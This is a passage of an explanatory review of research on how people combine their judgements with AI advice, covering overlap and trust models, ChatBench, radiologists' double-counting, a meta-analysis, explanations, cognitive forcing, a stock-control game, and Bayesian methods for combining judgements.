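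Undertrust helps little in this example because, at such high overlap, even perfect weights add only a tenth of a point to the person's unaided accuracy. Undertrust is also a poor substitute for knowing the overlap, since the weight of 0.3 that helps at an overlap of 0.9 lowers accuracy by two points at zero overlap. Kong and colleagues prove that giving the AI less than full weight can improve accuracy only when the AI is less capable than the person.

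### Complementarity, impairment and automation

For a person who ignores overlap entirely, Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds. The pair beats the person alone if

τ_A > τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and the AI alone beats the pair if

τ_A > τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

An AI below the lower threshold puts the pair in the impairment region, where the person does best unaided. Between the thresholds is complementarity, and above the upper one is automation, where the AI does best alone. For a person who is 76.0% accurate, the thresholds correspond to these accuracies for the AI:

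| Overlap | Weight on the AI | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none | up to 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | none | up to 78.8% | above 78.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | below 65.8% | 65.8% to 76.5% | above 76.5% |

More overlap narrows the complementarity region from both ends, and complete overlap eliminates it. Less trust lowers both thresholds, so a weaker AI can be useful, but the AI also outperforms the pair at a lower skill level. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend withholding the advice in the impairment region, showing it in the complementarity region, and letting the AI decide in the automation region.

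In the model, a more capable AI can also make the pair less accurate. At an overlap of 0.9 and full weight, replacing an AI that is 58.8% accurate with one that is 64.7% accurate lowers the pair's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%. The better AI has more cues, but the person already has most of them, so more cues are counted twice. Improving the AI beyond 64.7% raises the pair's accuracy. At full weight, extra capability can lower accuracy only while the AI has less than a third of the person's capability, whatever the overlap. The effect is small, and few people would choose to consult an AI that weak.

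MIT's press release about the study, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, makes stronger claims. According to the release, high overlap and strong correlation neglect make the team worse than either party alone. But in the model, when a person who ignores overlap does worse with the AI than alone, the pair still beats the AI alone. The release also quotes a co-author, Amine Bennouna, who compares the problem to an echo chamber in which the AI's agreement makes people surer of a mistake. Agreement never changes a yes-or-no answer in the model, so it can't lower accuracy there, though the added confidence could matter if it leads a radiologist to skip a further test.

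### The ChatBench test

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a public dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers analysed only workers who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and answered again. After they excluded cases where the AI gave no definite answer, 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers remained.

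The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so this pairing falls in the automation region. They scored lower than GPT-4o because they finished right on only 51 questions that it got wrong, and wrong on 89 that it got right. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to separate complementarity from automation.

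Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the rational weight. Yet they followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Both figures can hold because the weight applies to log-odds. On most questions, the AI was either right every time or wrong every time over repeated attempts, which Kong and colleagues code as log-odds of about ±5.3. Multiplying 5.3 by 0.285 gives about 1.5, which is still more than the 1.3 for a worker who said they were very confident.

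This way of measuring the AI's evidence may exaggerate the undertrust. The analysis bases that evidence on up to 50 attempts by the AI at the same question, but the workers saw only one response. A worker who doesn't know that the AI answered a question correctly 50 times out of 50 has reason to be less certain than that record would justify.

To test what better-calibrated trust could achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settles each disagreement by picking the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, who, unlike the rule, could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes spot that it was wrong.

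ChatBench provides less evidence about double-counting. Both AIs were much more accurate than the workers, and the estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap was about 0.2 in maths and close to zero in moral reasoning. The model predicts no impairment under those conditions, and none appeared. The data also don't give a precise estimate of awareness. One estimation method puts it at 0.315 and another at 1, its maximum, and the two methods give different answers about which AI overlapped more with the workers. Kong and colleagues can rule out complete neglect of overlap, but not much else. They also assigned the two AIs to regions by comparing accuracy scores directly, without using the thresholds, so the exercise doesn't test whether the thresholds are correct.

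GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading AI systems of late 2026. If people kept weighing advice as the ChatBench workers did, the model predicts that stronger AIs would move further into the automation region. If there is any overlap, a person who ignores it eventually does worse than the AI alone. At a weight of 0.285, this happens even without overlap once the AI has about 2.3 times the person's capability, which for someone who is 76% accurate means an AI that is 86% accurate.

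A Bayes-rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they would give its advice more weight as it improved. If the AI already had all of their cues, they would match it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the model by the same team, therefore forecasts that automation will outperform people using AI if AI keeps improving but their use of it does not. Training or outcome feedback might improve that use.

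### Double-counting among radiologists

Stronger evidence of double-counting comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' clinical histories. The first version of the study came out in July 2023, before most work on how people use chatbots.

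Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the X-ray in every case and varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither. One group of 159 read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient to help them forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

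By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' predictions was more accurate still, so using both could improve accuracy. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They also took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

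The average did not change because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's advice when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when the AI was unsure. The advice also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula similar to Kong and colleagues', with separate weights on the radiologist's own log-odds and on the AI's evidence. The best-fitting version gave radiologists' own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. Open distrust doesn't explain the low weight on the AI's evidence, since just 16% of radiologists in a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

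Underweighting alone can't account for the harm. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, so any decision they change is better given what they know. The radiologists must therefore have misjudged what the AI's evidence added to their own. This matches the best-fitting version of the formula, in which they treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

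A made-up case shows how this leads to error. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI reports 30% based on the same shadow. The AI has added nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is above the base rate, so a radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence would multiply the odds by almost four and end at 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end at about 40%. That is still too high, but low trust in the AI removes most of the error, as Kong and colleagues' model implies.

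The real readings followed the same logic. Agarwal and colleagues sorted them by what double-counting would do:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves them the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves them the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

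Error here is the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' verdict. The fitted formula correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but underestimates their size, so double-counting probably explains only part of them. The sorting also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities reflect all the information that both they and the AI took from the X-ray, which nobody can check directly.

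Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work on separate cases. For airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, they calculated who should decide each case given how radiologists actually use the AI. Even when a missed diagnosis is very harmful, the best plan involves a radiologist in only about half the cases, and in most of those the radiologist doesn't see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own evidence, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

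### When the weight isn't fixed

In both models, a person multiplies the AI's evidence by the same number in every case. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected enough judgements to check this. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the source of the information, here an AI.) They showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, one from before the advice and one from after.

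Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how reliable the AI was. It labeled 83% of people over 21 as "over", along with 30% of those who weren't. Given these rates, a rational person who treated the advice as independent would multiply the odds by about 2.8 whenever the AI's answer was "over". Someone who initially put the chance that a person was over 21 at 2.5% would move up by only 4 points, and someone who started at 45% would move up by 24. But on average, participants who started at 10% or less went from 2.5% to 31.8%, while those who started between 40% and 50% moved by about 8 points. Participants who were told the AI's reliability behaved much like those who weren't.

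No single weight on log-odds can produce this pattern. Kovach and colleagues got a better fit from a simpler rule. People whose belief conflicts with the recommendation move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with it, and everyone else stays where they are. On average, participants stopped moving once they thought "over" was at least 62% likely and the AI agreed. This is some evidence against the echo-chamber account, since agreement from the AI hardly made people more confident. But these participants saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, which may lead to a different kind of reasoning.

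Other simplifications in Kong and colleagues' model seem less serious. The model assumes that yes and no are equally likely at the outset, but they show that with uneven odds the impairment and automation regions can only grow. The normal distribution is a fair approximation when many small cues add up, but a poor one for cases like Meehl's broken leg, where a single fact outweighs everything else.

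The weight people give AI advice can also change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and only 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI is usually right, or they may have come to rely on it too much. The falling rejection rate is equally consistent with both explanations, and only checking the flagged scans against the patients' true condition could distinguish them.

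## What experiments on joint performance have found

The clinical studies and ChatBench cover only a few tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues covered a wider range in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. They searched three research databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers include 106 experiments and 370 effects, since many experiments tested several kinds of AI advice or measured performance in several ways.

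To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment that scored people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, with enough detail to calculate Hedges' *g*. This rule leaves out the many studies that never test the AI alone. It also leaves out tasks that either a person or an AI can't do alone.

### The average result

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74), a result called augmentation. They did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not usually achieve complementarity. If scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the typical pair would finish about six points above the person alone and about two points below the better of the two.

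The figure for augmentation may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish studies more readily when AI helps people, but no such signs for complementarity. The experiments also disagreed widely. About 98% of the variation in the complementarity effects reflects something other than chance differences between samples, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular task. Two splits account for some of the disagreement:

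| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The result for creative tasks rests on only 34 effects, and its interval includes zero. The data support pairs doing relatively better at creating than at deciding, but they don't establish that pairs do better at creative tasks than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can do. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so neither could specialise. The three experiments that did assign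 separate parts in advance had an average effect of 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

### Fake reviews and birds

The split by ability is the larger of the two, and Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from one earlier paper. In the first, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They saw each review with the AI's verdict, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The second task used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs, with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

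A rough calculation shows how differently people handled disagreements with the AI in the two tasks. It assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the person keeps any answer the two share. Out of 100 hotel reviews, only the AI is right on about 33 and only the person on about 15. Following the AI every time would settle 33 of these 48 disagreements correctly. A final score of 69 means that people settled only about 29 correctly. They would have done equally well by overruling the AI in a random 22% of disagreements, so the score is no evidence that they could tell which of its verdicts were wrong.

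Out of 100 bird photographs, only the person is right on about 22 and only the AI on about 14. Someone who always kept their own answer would get 22 of those 36 right, and no other fixed rule would do better. A final score of 90 requires getting about 31 of them right, so people must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits these two cases, because someone who scores 55% on yes-or-no questions has little basis for judging the AI's answers. It also fits the clinical studies, where people failed to spot enough of a stronger AI's errors.

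Most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis predate today's models, because the search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. About 85% of the effects concern choices between fixed options. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about how people take advice from earlier decision aids, but weak evidence about writing or programming with the models of late 2026.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

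Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear difference between experiments in which the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence and those in which it didn't. They suggested that researchers should put less effort into these features. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reply that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use this information. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers, so participants could finish without discovering that the AI did poorly on a certain kind of case.

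Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues compared those conditions with the rest, again measuring *g* against the better of the two parties alone:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 effects | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 effects |
| Conditions with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects |

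The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Both intervals for feedback include zero, so neither figure establishes complementarity. There is stronger evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with losses. When explanations were given, the estimated difference between conditions with and without feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, but feedback made no clear difference when explanations were absent.

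Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the outcome. A participant who learns that the AI was wrong can reread its reasons and see what a bad one looks like. Without knowing the outcome, the participant may find bad reasons as convincing as good ones.

The intervals for feedback are wide because 98 effects from 10 papers contain much less information than 98 separate studies would. Effects from the same paper often share a task, an AI and even participants, so they tend to be correlated. The estimate for feedback with explanations uses only 24 effects. The experiments also vary so much that a few unusual ones can change the average a lot.

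None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so more data of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show that feedback caused the better results. The analysis compares different experiments, and researchers who give feedback may also choose easier tasks, pay for accuracy or use an AI whose mistakes are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adjusting for one other recorded feature each time, and the effects stayed in the same direction. These adjustments can't rule out the combined influence of several features, or the influence of features that nobody recorded.

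They also examined three studies that published results for every case. Where participants had useful signals to learn from, they came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them. This is evidence of learning, but agreeing more with a better AI only brings the pair's score closer to the AI's. To score higher than the AI, people must learn which cases it gets wrong.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Most of the diseases in the chest X-ray experiment have no definitive test that could provide reliable feedback.

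### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

An AI explanation gives reasons for a recommendation, for instance by highlighting the words in a review that most influenced it. Designers hope that people will reject the recommendation when the reasons look wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies that seemed to support this hope. In all eight, people given explanations came closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone.

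Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. After each item, all of them learned whether they had been right.

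People working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

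The LSAT explanations show how this can happen. No program at the time could write good ones, so the researchers shortened the explanations of correct answers in a test preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. Participants therefore read a plausible argument for the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and only those who could already see the flaw in a bad argument could tell from it that the AI was wrong.

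Book reviews were an exception, where explanations made participants more accurate on the items the AI got wrong. Most people working alone got those items right, so the AI's errors were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the errors and became more careful. The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made participants less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but didn't raise overall accuracy, since people who doubt the AI still have to work out the right answer.

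Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data and combined all the versions of the AI's advice. The last two columns compare people who had the AI with people working alone, in percentage points:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
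| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with the AI did worse than people alone on all 23 items the AI got wrong across the three tasks. The pairs still came out ahead overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong. They achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain they would have made by taking the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answering as well as a person alone. The LSAT result is also less certain than it looks. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample of the similar questions the researchers might have used, the pair's lead over whichever of the two did better alone was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

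Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* also found that explanations can change how often people overrule an AI without improving their choices. In the experiment, some explanations drew attention to gender and others to factors relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI after the explanations about gender, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate. The best explanation may also depend on the reader. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that, in a game of guessing places, the type of explanation that helped people and AI do better together varied with a person's openness and experience.

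### Thinking before accepting advice

One reason explanations fail may be that people don't study them. Examining each one takes effort, and *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. To save effort, they can form a general opinion of the AI and follow or ignore its advice accordingly.

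Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what psychologists call cognitive forcing, designs that interrupt this habit. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In one forcing design, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they clicked a button to see it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

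| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy practically unchanged. Even with forcing, people given wrong advice did far worse than people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 67% of the remaining meals with forcing and 72% without it. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded figures, but they suggest that the extra thought led people to reject some good advice along with the bad.

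Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button. Deciding first may also have a drawback. The clinicians in the seven studies described earlier decided first, and in the four failures they mostly kept their own answer even when it was wrong.

Participants did not much like the forcing designs and rated them as more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might choose the version that leaves people most exposed to the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, forcing led people who enjoy demanding mental work to make fully correct choices more often, but the improvement among others was too small to distinguish from chance.

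A more recent approach is to give people only part of the explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, people could check a suggestion directly, by adding up the lengths along a path or rereading a sentence. The method may be less effective when such checks aren't possible.

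### Managing stock with a language model

The AI in most of these experiments gave a verdict and perhaps a short reason. A language model can process a written description of a situation and generate an argument for a course of action. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested whether this helps people manage a shop's stock. In each period of their game, a player decides how many units of a product to order. The player can lose sales by ordering too few or pay more for storage by ordering too many, and deliveries may arrive late or never.

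The 69 players each played up to three games based on real clothing sales. In one game they received a recommendation from a standard stock-control formula and made the final decision. In another they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning. In the remaining game the model placed the orders, and the player could give it written guidance every four periods. Each game's score was its profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

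| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Player, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with guidance from the player | 0.464 |
| Player, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

Players who had the model's advice scored about 10% higher than the player or the model alone, whichever did better. Guidance every four periods brought no such gain. The games suggest why the players' final say mattered. In one, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit. The model didn't always account for this, and players raised the orders it recommended. In another, players cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn.

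The 10% figure depends on what counts as a person alone. Every player used the formula, because Baek and colleagues wanted to represent how companies already manage stock. Their result shows that, when both have the formula, a person and a language model do better together than either does alone. It doesn't show how an entirely unaided person would compare.

A group can also show an average gain even if no player does better with the model than the better of the two would have done alone. Suppose weak players copy the model and strong players ignore it. Each player then only matches the better of the two, but the group's average can still exceed both the players' average alone and the model's score. Baek and colleagues therefore also compared players who had the model's advice against a stricter baseline, the higher of each player's own score and the model's. The average gain over this baseline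 was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

No one played the same game both with and without the model's advice, so the researchers couldn't observe any individual's gain. They could still put a lower limit on the share of players who gained. If *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people whose stricter baseline is at or below a score *t*, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share who score at or below *t* with the model's advice, then

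share who gain ≥ the largest value of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*)

For example, if 70% of people would score 0.5 or less on the baseline but only 30% do with advice, at least 40% must have moved above 0.5. The estimated limits were 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games.

The two lower figures are weaker evidence than they seem because each game had only about 20 players per arrangement. The largest gap between two samples of that size will usually be above zero even if the advice makes no difference. The evidence that the group's average improved is considerably stronger than the evidence about how many individuals benefited.

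### Is working with AI a separate skill?

The players differed in how well they used the model's advice. Riedl and Weidmann studied whether people who do well alone also do well with AI, using 11,008 answers from 667 people in ChatBench. Most participants answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they happened to get. Someone working alone answers correctly with probability

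1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

where θ is the person's solo ability and β is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. A second equation of the same form applies when the person has an AI. It replaces θ with κ, the ability to answer questions with AI, and gives each question a new difficulty.

Solo ability and the ability to work with AI (κ) had a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among participants who answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of solo ability. The two abilities may therefore overlap more than 0.34 suggests, though even in this group solo ability leaves at least 38% of the variation in κ unexplained. An employer who tested people only on their own would not fully learn who works well with AI.

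Solo ability also mattered less when people had help from AI. A one-unit advantage in solo ability shrank to 0.46 units with AI, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 61% rather than 73%. The weakest participants gained most. This is partly a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

To explain κ, Riedl and Weidmann looked at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends. They had a language model score people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew or could do. People with higher scores tended to perform better with AI, but not clearly better alone. The evidence is tentative. The interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 1.26, and it includes zero under some other reasonable statistical assumptions. The scores also come from the same messages that prompted the AI's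 answers, so they may partly measure skill at writing prompts.

### One dataset, two verdicts

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (Their project page gives 29 and 23 points, from an earlier version of the analysis.) They call these gains synergy, but the gains are relative to people working alone, so they measure augmentation. They also find that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which would be complementarity. Kong and colleagues, using the same dataset, found that GPT-4o alone did better.

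The main difference is the score each team gives the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o at 71%, and Kong and colleagues at 88.4%. The two teams analysed different subsets of the data, but the test format probably matters more. The 71% is close to GPT-4o's result in a few-shot test, where the prompt includes some example questions with their answers. The dataset also records 50 free-text attempts by the AI at each question, and Kong and colleagues used up to 50 attempts per question. People in the experiment chatted with the AI and read its free-text responses. The higher baseline is therefore fairer for comparing them with an AI that works the same way, and people with GPT-4o score below it.

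The baseline also affects the claim that people gained even on questions the AI couldn't solve. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable if the AI got it right no more than half the time in the few-shot test. GPT-4o may have answered some of those questions correctly in conversation, and the person may have just accepted the answer.

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using the free-text attempts. When the person and the AI would each probably have been wrong, together they were 4.6 points more accurate than whichever was more likely to be right (0.9 to 8.1). This is better evidence that conversation can lead to answers neither would have found alone, though it concerns only the hardest cases.

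Participants also showed some skill in choosing between answers. For cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of correct AI answers that they adopted. Someone who kept their own answer equally often whether it was right or wrong would score 1, and someone who always chose correctly would score 2. The participants scored 1.47, compared with 1.41 for the endoscopists in the colorectal study and 1.07 for the radiologists in the knee study. The ChatBench participants therefore chose at least as well as those endoscopists, but they still didn't beat GPT-4o's free-text score, because so few of its answers needed correcting.

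### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments follows from how far ahead the AI was to begin with. The table shows the leads in percentage points, using Kong and colleagues' figures for ChatBench:

| Task | AI's lead over people alone | Pair's lead over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | −8 | +9 |
| Book reviews | −4 | +4 |
| Beer reviews | +3 | +5 |
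| LSAT questions | +7 | +4 |
| Fake hotel reviews | +18 | −4 |
| ChatBench, GPT-4o | +27 | −3 |
| Meals, forcing designs | +33 | −18 |

All four tasks on which people and the AI scored within ten points of each other showed complementarity, and none of the others did. The stock game fits this pattern, since the model scored only slightly higher than players without it. This doesn't prove that the size of the lead decides the outcome. Bansal and colleagues chose items that kept the AI's accuracy close to people's, and for the reviews they also paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI. Their results show that complementarity is possible under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions arise.

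Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment showed that a large lead doesn't rule out success either. Participants had photographs that the AI lacked, and they could settle on a price between the two estimates. Players in the stock game had both advantages, since they could order any quantity and sometimes noticed missing deliveries that the model had overlooked. In the hotel-review task, the person and the AI read the same text and chose between two answers, so a person who was barely better than chance could contribute little.

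The evidence is thinnest for creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that few studies of generative AI measured performance, and most of those that did compared people who had the AI with people who didn't. Such a study can show that writers produce better reports with a language model, but not whether the model would have written better reports alone.

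## Combining judgements and assigning cases by rule

In most of the experiments so far, the person made the final decision, so the pair's score depended on how well that person judged the AI. When a formula combines the two judgements or assigns the cases instead, the result depends on what its designers know about how well both have performed.

### Learning the weights from past answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) combined human and AI judgements of photographs they had distorted with visual noise in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They asked 145 people to sort the images into 16 categories, such as chair, boat or bear, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images and gave a probability for every category.

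The model assumes that the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher than the wrong ones. The machine outputs all its scores as probabilities, while the person reports only a choice and a rough confidence rating. The researchers use images with known answers to estimate how well each set of scores identifies the right category, how strongly the two sets correlate, and how the person's scores translate into confidence ratings. For a new image, the model uses the person's choice and rating and the machine's probabilities to infer the most probable category.

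Let *d* be the average gap between a party's score for the right category and its score for a wrong one, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the person's scores and the machine's. The gap for the combined judgement is then

√[ (*d*_H² + *d*_M² − 2ρ*d*_H*d*_M) / (1 − ρ²) ]

The combined gap is never smaller than the larger of the two separate gaps. With the right weights, the formula does at least as well as the better party, because it can give zero weight to a party whose judgement adds nothing. The radiologists who double-counted the AI's evidence gave it too much weight, so they could do worse than the better party alone.

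Steyvers and colleagues set a higher standard for a person and a machine working together than beating the better of the two. The mixed pair must beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, since a second opinion from another person or machine would also help. The correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines.

Suppose there are only two categories and each party is right 80% of the time alone. With those correlations, the formula gives accuracies of 84.9% for a mixed pair, 82.5% for two people and 81.9% for two machines. If the machine improves while the person stays at 80%, the mixed pair remains ahead until the machine reaches about 88%. After that, a second machine adds more than the person does. In the experiment, mixed pairs also did best only within a fairly narrow range, where people and machines were about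 equally accurate.

Confidence ratings also improved accuracy. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the formula used both parties' confidence. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's ratings, 70.1% without the machine's probabilities and 67.4% without either. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an easy way to improve accuracy, though it added only one percentage point here.

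A simpler method doesn't require the person to rate their confidence. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) multiply the machine's probability for each category by how often the person gives their current answer when that category is correct. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% probability to dog and 40% to cat, and the person says "cat". If the person says "cat" for 80% of cats and 10% of dogs, the products are 0.32 for cat and 0.06 for dog, so the probability of a cat is 0.32/0.38, or 84%.

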